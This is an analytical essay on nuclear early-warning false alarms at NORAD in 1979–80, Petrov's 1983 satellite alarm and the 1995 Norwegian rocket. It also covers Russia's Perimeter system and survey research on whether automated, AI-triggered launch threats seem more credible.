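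After four months of testing, NORAD's commander told the Air Force chief of staff that his investigators could not reproduce the failure that caused the false alarm, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both were responsible (Hartinger, 1980). The press had blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, and that version still circulates. Hartinger's account deserves more weight because his admission went against his own interest.

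### 28 May to 6 June 1980

The 1980 fault occurred later in the process, in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. NORAD continuously sent them messages to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A small computer called a multiplexer assembled the messages. A faulty chip in it began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, in different parts of the message and for different command posts.

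NORAD's staff could not see this because their own screen received its data by another route and showed no false counts, and they had no display of the outgoing data. In June 1980, a machine therefore sent missile counts to the nation's command posts in NORAD's name without anyone's approval and without notifying NORAD's staff. This is level 8 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody took protective action. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described this alarm and the two longer ones to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which supplies most of the timings.

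At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. No other command post saw anything. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of a launch. SAC had still ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines within two minutes of the first false display. The screen cleared, then at minute six it showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars. At minute 12 the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles. The duty officer there called a display conference, and shortly afterwards the screen showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had apparently landed.

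Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a threat assessment conference anyway, to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that kind of conference also triggered protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. The launch was not automated, but the people responsible followed the procedure about as mechanically as software would have.

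The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later. NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and a program that engineers had added to catch it failed to do so. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the alternate centre's showed 2,020, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

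The sources disagree about whether the second alarm, on 6 June, led to a threat assessment conference. GAO lists it among those that did, but a White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers kept it below that level. Brown mentions only a display conference, and Marsh's total for 1980 is too low to include a third threat assessment conference, so GAO's list is probably wrong.

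Sources disagree on the date of a famous anecdote. Robert Gates, later CIA director, wrote that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. The National Security Archive placed the call on 9 November 1979, but that alarm began around breakfast time. Kimball places it on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour much better. The figure of 2,200 also looks like the output of the faulty chip in the 1980 alarm, which put twos among zeros. However, Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the 1979 alarm, so his secondhand account may have merged the two events.

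### People or sensors

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the electronic part of the system had produced false information and the human part had judged it correctly. Brown made the same argument to Carter in a memo that Time quoted. He conceded that the automated parts might sometimes mislead, but saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step based on ambiguous computer data.

The rival explanation is that independent sensors prevented a launch and that almost anyone could have read them. Both explanations are consistent with the fact that nobody launched a missile, so we can't use the outcome to choose between them. It helps to consider what would have happened if one of the two safeguards had been missing.

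Without independent sensors, the officers of November 1979 would have seen a convincing attack on four matching screens, and their only reason for doubt would have been that relations with Moscow were fairly calm. That seems unlikely to have been enough, so the radars were the main reason they recognized the alarm as false.

The June alarms were easier to recognize as false. SAC and the other posts received data from the satellites and the coastal radars directly as well as through NORAD. According to Brown, the direct readings appeared on the same boards as the false counts, and they showed nothing. Hart and Goldwater give two further reasons why officers rejected the warning: the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Both clues came from the chip's erratic failure rather than from a sensor. If the chip had sent the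 same plausible count to every post, only the sensor readings and NORAD's own screen, which showed no attack, would have contradicted it.

Computers could have compared the two sets of data, but nobody had set them up to do it reliably, as the failed program of 6 June shows. People made the comparison, too late to stop the first reaction. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack, and did so even though the displays showed no sensor detections. Those instructions left the human in the loop at that step with no judgment to make.

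Two other threat assessment conferences show where redundancy helps less. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, received a call at four in the morning and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second sensor would only have confirmed that launch, and somebody still had to work out where the missile was going and what the Soviet Union was probably doing. Marsh writes that the sensor site had no sign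 of a launch in any of the six threat assessment conferences, which cannot be right for these two.

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. In testimony to Congress, GAO (1985) said that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, since bombers that take off can still return. The senators were worried by "an air of confusion" at the command posts after everyone had recognised the data as false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack during it. Brown, too, was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one.

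### What the alarms did to the odds

Marsh used the six threat assessment conferences to estimate how often false alarms on two different kinds of sensor would coincide. She assumed one false alarm a year, treated the alarms as independent, and calculated the chance of a second one within 27 minutes of the first. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the chance is about 0.00005, or one coincidence in about 19,467 years. She concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident if it waited for both kinds of sensor. If it acted on one, the expected time to an accidental launch could be as short as a year.

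By the same formula, two independent false alarms should fall within six minutes of each other about once in 87,600 years. On 3 June, SAC's screen showed an attack from submarines and, six minutes later, one supposedly detected by the northern radars. A single chip produced both false alarms. They would not have met Marsh's full condition, which also requires the two alarms to agree on launch and impact points, and the direct sensor feeds showed no attack. But the assumption of independence can fail badly when all the warning data passes through one computer before reaching the screen.

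Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, also used NORAD's data but reached the far more alarming conclusion that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. They assumed that the superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a crisis. Marsh also objected that two of them, in an earlier model, had counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, which gave 999 false alarms in seven years compared with her count of six. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count an alarm that duty officers dismiss within minutes, and whether leaders under pressure would wait for the second sensor.

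### Repairs

Within days of the June alarms, NORAD switched to a backup computer, and the command posts opened permanent voice circuits so that they could compare screens immediately. By October, NORAD had also added programs to trace each message from start to finish, added a display of everything going out, and changed the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings full of zeros. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should check NORAD's data against the direct feeds before alerting the crews. The Air Force built a separate $16 million computer centre for testing. NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before November 1979, but was refused for lack of funds.

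Two accounts of one repair seem to describe different levels of automation. In October 1980 Hart and Goldwater described an alarm that would sound at NORAD whenever the system transmitted a real warning. The system would act first and people would be informed afterward, which is level 7. Seven months later GAO reported that NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warning messages. If that means approving each one beforehand, release had moved to level 5 or lower. The two reports do not show why they differ. NORAD may have tightened the rule in between, or GAO may have described the commander's formal responsibility rather than a required manual step.

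Most of these repairs had little to do with the chip. The Pentagon blamed "faulty message design" as well as the component, and GAO pointed to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials preferred to blame a 46-cent part or a careless individual because this spared them from examining how they had designed and run the system.

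### The parts that did not fail

Accident inquiries focus on what failed. Hart and Goldwater's appendix gives the model number of the chip and lists four analyses of whether tarnish had made it fail. Their report explains in little more than a sentence that the satellites recognise a missile by comparing its heat with that of earlier Soviet launches. That part of the system had worked, so there was no need to explain it publicly in detail. Short of time, GAO concentrated on NORAD's headquarters and drew on NORAD's own documents and official positions, so its report is not a fully independent check on the Senate's findings.

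NORAD kept no count of small failures before June 1980, but its officials guessed that a computer or communications link sent out false information two or three times a year. The six-second alarm of 28 May was not publicly known until the National Security Archive published the evidence in 2012. These inquiries also could not reveal a launch that the sensors had missed, because officials would not have convened a conference about a launch they had not detected.

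The inquiries firmly establish only that in June 1980 a machine at NORAD could send false missile counts to other command posts without any human action, and that NORAD staff could not see it do so. This is hard to reconcile with the senators' assurance that experienced people evaluate the data "at every step of the process". Their investigation had found a step that no one was monitoring, and they had examined it only because it failed.

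## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

No government in Moscow has published anything like the Senate and GAO reports on NORAD's alarms. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents is virtually nonexistent. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Podvig is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents have come to light. The two best known are a satellite false alarm in September 1983 and the detection of a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995. Several participants have described the first, but they disagree about whether the warning went up the chain of command before a person had approved it.

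### Satellites that looked along the edge of the Earth

The 1983 alarm came from a satellite of the Oko ("eye") series. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), Oko sensors could detect a burning missile against black space but not against the Earth's surface. The satellites therefore flew elongated orbits that rose to almost 40,000 kilometres and viewed the American missile fields from the side, so that a climbing missile would appear just above the planet's edge. Each satellite could watch the fields well enough only while it was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile, which was about six hours a day.

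Four satellites, each watching for six hours a day, could just cover 24 hours. The designers planned for nine, mainly so that several could watch the same area and sunlight would be less likely to blind them all at once. Podvig's table of launches and estimated lifetimes lists seven working in late September 1983. That gives an average of 1.75 on watch, so for part of the day there was no second satellite to compare with.

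Because of the slanting view, sunlight reflected from the ground also passed through a great deal of air, which absorbed much of the glare. Forden and colleagues suspect that this protection failed. They calculate that near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the satellite Cosmos 1382 lined up. Clouds above most of the absorbing air could then have reflected sunlight into the sensor in a concentrated beam instead of scattering it in all directions. They call this a guess, but it fits the Soviet Union's decision in 1984 to station an Oko satellite in geosynchronous orbit over the Atlantic, where it viewed the same fields from a very different angle.

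### What Petrov saw and did

The satellites sent their images to Serpukhov-15, a control station about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow. The duty officer on the night of 26 September was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a specialist in the system's software. In a 2013 interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled a siren and a red screen that read "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike".

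A detection had to pass 28 or 29 automatic checks before it reached Petrov, who found it suspicious that this one had passed them all so cleanly. His only other source of information on site was a group of operators watching pictures from the satellites' smaller telescopes, which gave a wide view of the Earth in visible and infrared light. The operators saw no missiles, but Petrov told the BBC that they were only a support service and that the rules required him to go by the computer. He also reasoned, according to Forden and colleagues, that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. In a 2015 Associated Press interview, published by The Times of Israel as *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, he said his confidence at the time was "only 50/50".

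### What his commanders remembered

*Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility") (Pozdeev [Поздеев], 2019) includes accounts from three of the generals involved. Yuri Votintsev commanded the Soviet missile and space defence forces. Nikolai Sobinov commanded Petrov's unit and reached the command post that night after Petrov had made his report. Yevgeny Gavrilin sat on the inquiry for the directorate that had ordered the system from industry.

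Their memories differ on basic facts. Votintsev dates the alarm to July 1983, while Sobinov gives the night of 25–26 September and remembers it as his first meeting with Votintsev in his new post. Votintsev says that Varennikov, a first deputy chief of the General Staff, led the inquiry, but Gavrilin names Shabanov, a deputy defence minister. Votintsev says he watched the defence minister accept the findings without a question or a reprimand, whereas a semi-official history that Podvig cites mentions a "stern conversation" between the minister and the system's chief designer.

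Votintsev and Gavrilin disagree less about the cause. Votintsev blames software that could not cope with heightened solar activity. Gavrilin blames the moment when the satellite's field of view crossed the line between day and night, which he compares to driving out of a dark tunnel into daylight. In both explanations, as in the one about clouds, sunlight caused an error in a program that its developers had not prepared for it.

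Gavrilin writes that for three days and nights during the inquiry, Votintsev's side tried to clear the duty crew and blame the equipment, while the designers' representatives tried to blame the crew. There was hardly any physical evidence, he adds, because the fault had occurred in space. Petrov believed that investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat. Gavrilin's account partly supports him, and it carries weight because Gavrilin's directorate had no stake in Petrov's reputation.

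### Whether the alarm waited for Petrov

Two later sources disagree about whether the warning went up the chain automatically. Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general consulted for PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), said that the satellites were still in trial operation and not yet connected to the control loop. The article adds that the duty officer had to report every alarm to a higher centre, which did the analysis. Podvig, in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), wrote that once the computer had classified a signal as a launch, the alarm went up the chain automatically, especially if it showed more than one missile. The accounts imply different levels of automation on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for the release of the warning.

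| Account | What happened to the alarm | Nearest level for release |
|---|---|---|
| Votintsev, in Pozdeev | Petrov stopped it from reaching the warning system's main command post | 5 or lower |
| Sobinov, in Pozdeev | The main command post received it, and Petrov then reported it false | 7, if no one on the crew sent it |
| Gavrilin, in Pozdeev | It stayed inside the system and never reached the country's main command posts | 5 or lower for the step to the General Staff |
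| Petrov, in the BBC interview | Superiors would have learned of an attack from his telephone call | 5 or lower, if the call was the only channel |
| PIR Center | The officer had to pass on every alarm | 5 or lower, with no discretion |
| Podvig, for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project | The computer sent it up the chain | 7 |

Some of the conflict between the accounts arises because they describe different parts of the alarm's route. An alarm had to go from Serpukhov-15 to the warning system's main command post, and from there to the General Staff. Sobinov describes the first leg and Gavrilin the second, so both can be right.

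The evidence favours automatic transmission for the first leg. Petrov told the BBC that he sat frozen for some time before he picked up the telephone. If Sobinov is right that the main command post already had the data when Petrov called the alarm false, it got them without Petrov's approval. Someone else on the crew could have sent them, but none of the accounts mentions such a person. Forden and colleagues also noticed that, in Petrov's story, the General Staff seemed to be calling him for more information, which is more likely if people above him had already seen an alarm. Votintsev, the commander who gave the contrary version, was not in the room, apparently got the month wrong, and had reason to prefer a story in which his officers contained the error. Sobinov's version is less flattering to his own unit, since it says that his command post sent out false data.

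The evidence that the alarm went to the General Staff automatically is weaker. Forden and colleagues called it possible in 2000. Podvig, one of that paper's three authors, stated it as a fact in 2022, but in 2025 he again called it "possible" and mentioned only alarms of "a massive launch". These statements share an author and should count as one source. Votintsev gives some independent support, writing that the warning system's command posts automatically sent warnings to special displays, called Krokus, at the headquarters of the high command. But he was describing the finished system and does not say whether it worked that way in 1983.

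The answer may also depend on how the computer labelled five missiles. General Votintsev remembers a false report of a mass launch, while General Sobinov remembers one of single missiles. If only "massive" alarms skipped human approval, this alarm skipped it by Votintsev's account but not by Sobinov's.

The rest of the evidence fits badly with Lata's claim that the satellites were outside the control loop, which would make the whole question moot. Podvig and Votintsev both say that the system went on combat duty in 1982, and a false alarm in an experimental system would hardly have needed a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister. The PIR Center article is openly hostile to Petrov's fame, which it attributes to propaganda, but it fairly points out that his accounts conflict. In some interviews he said that the rules forbade him to use what the operators at the monitors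 saw, and in others that their seeing nothing helped him decide. Under the first account, he had to overrule the computer on judgment alone, without the separate, if modest, evidence that the second gives him.

It is also unclear whether Petrov broke any rules. The BBC calls his conduct a breach of instructions, but Sobinov says he told Votintsev that night that Petrov and the crew had followed their written instruction correctly. Sobinov would have had to answer for a breach, so he is not a neutral witness either.

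The designers, at least, seem to have wanted people to do little of the assessing. Podvig writes that they took particular pride in having computers do it. Vladimir Strelnikov, the first commander of the early-warning army, recalled in the same Russian volume that planners treated the crews' equipment as secondary. At the main command post, two people faced about a hundred indicators that looked nearly alike, and the digit 1 on the big board could have four contradictory meanings, depending on where and when it lit up. After the officers complained, the chief designer replaced these displays with plain Russian text.

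### From an alarm to a launch order

Petrov's importance also depends on what his superiors would have done. Podvig describes three command centres above Serpukhov-15, belonging to the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If the General Staff validated an alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call over a dedicated network called Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a preliminary command from portable terminals called Cheget, the "nuclear suitcases".

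The preliminary command made Soviet forces physically able to carry out a launch order, which they could not do in peacetime, but it did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and only after that could the leadership order a launch. The preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to order the launch if the leaders were dead. This arrangement was connected with the Perimeter system.

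On this account, a confirmed alarm in 1983 would at worst have produced a preliminary command. Podvig says Soviet planners had considered launch on warning and rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and radars on Soviet soil detected incoming warheads too late for leaders to decide what to do. Satellites could detect a launch much earlier, but he thinks they did not give leaders more time to decide, presumably because leaders would not have acted on satellite warnings alone.

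The BBC article says the opposite, that Soviet protocol called for nuclear retaliation. Some of this disagreement may come from translation. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, lists a "launch-on-warning strike" among the main Soviet options, yet says that leaders would decide to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear strike on the country. "Launch-on-warning strike" is probably a translation of *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, a Russian term that Podvig translated in 2022 as "launch under attack." By this he means firing the surviving missiles after the first explosions, while the attack is still going on.

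Podvig's case is stronger because it explains why the Soviet Union built the system as it did, but it rests partly on testimony. His sources include a book by Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet missile officer, and his interview with Gennady Khromov about the history of the Soviet strategic forces. Podvig also concedes that the system technically allowed a true launch on warning, so the delay depended on leaders choosing to wait.

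### 25 January 1995

The Norwegian rocket alarm involved the higher part of this chain. The rocket carried scientific instruments and took off from the Andøya range in northern Norway. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, Russian radar operators issued an alert about an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, which a general on duty received on a Krokus terminal. He decided to send the alert to the highest levels, perhaps because he feared that even one missile could set off a disabling electromagnetic pulse. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear suitcase was then activated.

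If this is accurate, a person released the warning to the leadership, which puts that step at level 5 or lower. Alarms could still have been transmitted automatically in 1983, because a single missile belongs to the lowest class of alarm and Podvig suggests that machines may have forwarded only the highest. The 1995 case therefore reveals little about how the Russian system would have handled a report of a hundred missiles.

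The radar had detected a real rocket, and the mistake was in identifying it, though the Federation of American Scientists calls the episode a major malfunction of the early-warning system. The Oko satellites could help only to a limited extent, because their designers had built them to watch American land-based missile fields and had deliberately left out sea-based missiles. The network was close to full strength in January 1995, so it could probably have shown that no missiles were rising from Montana or North Dakota. That would have been evidence against an all-out attack, but it would not have ruled out a single missile from a submarine, which the Russians reportedly feared.

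How close the event came to a launch depends on what activating the suitcase meant. In another post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Podvig argues that leaders who receive a warning do not have to rush, because they can issue the preliminary command and wait. If the old procedure still applied, the active terminals meant that a conference had begun or was about to begin. A launch would still have required agreement on the preliminary command, explosions on Russian soil and a separate order.

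According to the 2001 chapter, Russian doctrine, unlike Soviet doctrine, allowed leaders to consider striking first if someone attacked key parts of the warning or command system. An electromagnetic pulse meant to disable communications could look like such an attack. These accounts don't indicate that Yeltsin or his advisers discussed striking first, but the rule about waiting for explosions may have protected Russia's rivals less in 1995 than it had in 1983.

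### How retelling changed the story

The 1983 alarm is now a standard example in writing about automation and nuclear weapons, and its details have changed in the retelling. The BBC article opens by saying that Petrov decided not to report the alerts to his superiors, but later says that he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* gives only the first version. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, more carefully says that Petrov did not report an attack, but adds that he was reprimanded for not following protocol. Petrov told the BBC that the reprimand was for mistakes in the logbook.

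Depp and Scharre (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that Petrov reported a malfunction, as he said he did, and that he doubted the alarm partly because early-warning radars had not picked up the missiles. The lack of radar confirmation is unlikely to have been a good reason for doubt at the time. Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' notice of missiles that take about half an hour to arrive, and Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called two minutes after the alarm, so radars would have shown nothing by then even in a real attack. The radar detail may have started with the operators who watched the telescope pictures, whom the BBC calls "satellite radar operators".

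The change from "reported it as false" to "did not report it" matters most for automation. If the leadership heard nothing because Petrov kept silent, the system must have needed his consent to send a warning. If he telephoned to correct an alarm that the computer had already sent, he could only object afterwards. The better evidence supports the second account, with the alarm having already gone at least as far as the warning system's main command post, although writers who want an example of a human in the loop tend to tell the first.

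Participants' accounts are fairly reliable on what they could see and had no reason to misreport. They agree that the computer reported launches, that sunlight caused the error and that Petrov judged the alarm false. The accounts are much less reliable on the path the message took, because an officer at a console cannot see a computer forward data to another command post. The crew's written instruction, which Sobinov mentions, might establish that path, but no historian of the alarm quotes it.

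## Russia's Perimeter system and present warning network

Perimeter is a Soviet-built system, still in Russian service, for sending a launch order after a nuclear attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand and describe it as a machine that would retaliate on its own. This image helps Russia deter an attack, because an enemy gains little by killing the Russian leadership if the missiles will launch anyway. Russian statements about Perimeter's automation may therefore be intended to describe the system, to threaten enemies, or both.

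### How Perimeter works

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gave the first public account of the system, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with US officials. According to Blair, the General Staff activates the system in advance by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Instruments then monitor for a loss of contact with the General Staff and for nearby nuclear explosions. If they detect both, the equipment assembles a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away. Rockets at those sites, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, record the order and launch automatically. They broadcast it for about half an hour as they fly over the missile fields, and the missiles below fire without any action by their crews.

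Soviet forces tested the relay on 13 November 1984. US intelligence tracked two missiles launched 40 minutes apart, and Blair learned that the first had passed the launch order to the second. He places the first launch at the Kapustin Yar test range. The Russian business outlet RBC (2026), citing the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, places it near Polotsk in Belarus. Both say that the second missile, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, received the order by radio and flew to Kamchatka. Tracking data can confirm both flights, but not whether a person approved the order. RBC dates the start of combat duty to January 1985.

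Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, distinguishes Perimeter from the command post that would issue the launch order, although the nickname "Dead Hand" is used for both. Perimeter is one of several communication systems that can carry such an order. The order would come from one of Russia's several reserve command posts, which include aircraft and a bunker called Object 1335 inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Everyone agrees that Perimeter's rockets relay the order automatically once they have it, but people disagree about who or what issues it.

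### The last step in the bunker

Blair wrote in 1993 that Perimeter needed a small team for "certain mechanical procedures" but was otherwise "totally automated". Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, identifies Blair's source as Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control. Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected command post made the final decision. West Hawaii Today (2012), in an article about Yarynich, calls the system "partially automatic". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 Wired article, describes a single man with a launch button in a hidden bunker. These accounts are not fully independent, because Yarynich also spoke to Wired.

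An internal Soviet memo from 1985 is firmer evidence. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the defence industry department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was not getting enough attention. Under the proposal, leaders would switch the system to automatic when war seemed close and tell the enemy they had done so. Belyakov would have had little reason to complain if this arrangement were already in use, so the memo strongly suggests that people still took the last step in launching a retaliatory strike at the time. It doesn't show what Russia has done since.

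If a crew decides whether to launch, Perimeter is closer to delegation than to automation. Blair compared it to the American practice, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, of authorising military commanders to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

Podvig doubts that it matters much whether a crew or an automatic circuit acts at this point. If an officer deep in a mountain turns a key whenever a red light comes on, he argues, wiring the light directly to the key changes little. But officers don't always act on a signal. Yarynich described an incident in which the Rocket Forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake, which Khodorkovsky dates to the 1970s. One missile division raised its readiness as the procedure required, but the others recognised the command as an error. The command rockets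 would bypass these crews.

A crew in the reserve post would have less information than those divisions had. It could not telephone the leadership, because lost contact is one of the conditions for launching. A single explosion in Moscow could meet both conditions by setting off the sensors and destroying the command centre, so the two checks are not independent. A crew might still wonder whether one explosion was an accident. Podvig, citing his interview with Khromov, writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single detonation for that reason. An automatic system would make the same exception only if its designers had programmed it to. A crew could also prevent the launch by freezing or refusing.

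### Russian statements about automation

In September 2026 the Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group founded by Khodorkovsky, reported large-scale construction at Object 1335. Danwatch's figures, relayed by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026), come from procurement records for 2018 to 2024 and include at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement and 182 ventilation units. The purchases show that Russia wants a bunker that can survive an attack, and filters against radioactive dust suggest that people will work there. Their presence wouldn't show who would issue a launch order, since an automatic command post would also need maintenance staff. Podvig rejects the claim in many news reports that Russia had reactivated the Dead Hand, because nobody had ever deactivated it.

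The claims about automation come from Russian officers, politicians and journalists. The table shows whether each claim specifies a step, who or what carries it out, and under what condition.

| Statement | Step | Who or what performs it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergei Karakaev, commander of the missile forces, 2011: Perimeter's rockets can deliver a launch order | Relaying the order | The rockets | Ordinary channels cannot reach some launchers |
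| Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of the Security Council, 2025: remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" can be | None | None | None |
| Colonel Y. Andreev, 2025: Object 1335 went on combat duty in 2023 | None | None | None |
| Viktor Khalin, retired major general, 2026: an automatic retaliatory strike is technically possible | The strike as a whole | A machine | None |
| Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026: software decides whether to launch the command rockets | Issuing the order | An AI-based system | Signs of a nuclear strike, such as seismic shocks with bursts of radiation |

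Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* quotes Karakaev's statement from a newspaper interview. The statement meets all three tests, and it is the best official evidence because he was speaking as commander of the forces concerned. But he discussed only the relay and did not say who would issue the order.

Medvedev's remark meets none of the tests. He directed it at Donald Trump on 31 July 2025, during a quarrel over the war in Ukraine, according to LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets*. He would be about equally likely to say it whether Russia had an automatic launcher or only wanted to be feared, so the remark is very weak evidence that Russia has one.

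Khalin is in a better position to know about the automation. He helped develop Perimeter, and according to the Ukrainian outlet TSN, he led work on a new control element that a secret decree ordered in 2005. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that he wrote in 2022 about preparations to put the automation on trial duty, and in 2026 about the "technical possibility" of an automatic strike. He has also written in the newspaper *Veteran Missileman* that Russia can retaliate in both an "automated" mode, in which a person makes the final decision, and an "automatic" mode, in which the sequence runs without human involvement. If he is exaggerating, pride in his work is a more plausible motive than deterrence, because a newspaper for missile veterans is an unlikely place to threaten Washington.

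Even if Khalin is right, he describes only what the system can do. Khodorkovsky, who finds the claim alarming, acknowledges that leaders would first have to put the system into automatic mode. Podvig adds that the Soviet Union already had this capability in the 1980s and chose not to use it. Khalin's articles are therefore some evidence that an automatic mode exists today, but they give little indication of whether anyone plans to switch it on.

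The table's most specific claim, that an AI decides when to launch the command rockets, is also its least reliable. It comes from Marina Esina's article for Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), which gives no source for it and quotes a developer named "Vladimir Yarynin", probably a garbling of Valery Yarynich. The article also describes a timer that leaders could set after a missile warning, so that Perimeter would act unless they switched it off in time. That would be level 6, a different arrangement from software that draws its own conclusions.

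### Why a state might overstate automation

Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed rival are hard to believe because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that automation could make them more believable. They compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, and the other driver knows it. Leaders do something similar when they hand the launch decision to a computer, because fear of retaliation would not stop the computer from launching.

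Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the first version, he did not mention nuclear weapons. In the next, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. This threat had two versions. In one, Putin would control the launch, and in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public read one of these two versions, chosen at random, while Members of Parliament read both in random order.

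After each version, respondents estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left the decision to people.

| Effect of automation | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
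|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO crosses the line | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect (0.6 points) |
| Support for crossing the line falls | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear effect (1.6 points) |

The first survey stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second omitted that sentence because a real system might include an override, and the effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant. The MPs' results are also odd, because automation made them more willing to back down but didn't make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have expected voters to forgive them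 more easily for yielding to a machine. The survey included only 117 MPs, so the result needs to be replicated.

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first survey, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat. MPs' average estimate also rose, from about 34 to about 39 percent. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, which presents their findings to a wider readership, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automation made the threats more credible. That holds for the two public samples but not for the MPs, who are closer to the people a Russian leader would be trying to frighten.

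Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that states may be tempted to automate. Their results also suggest that states may be tempted to exaggerate how much they have automated. If opponents back down because they fear an automatic launch, a state can try to get the same benefit by talking about automation, without the risk that its own system will launch by mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz do not list Russia among the nuclear powers that have committed to limiting AI and automation in nuclear command, so Russian officials have no such commitment to contradict.

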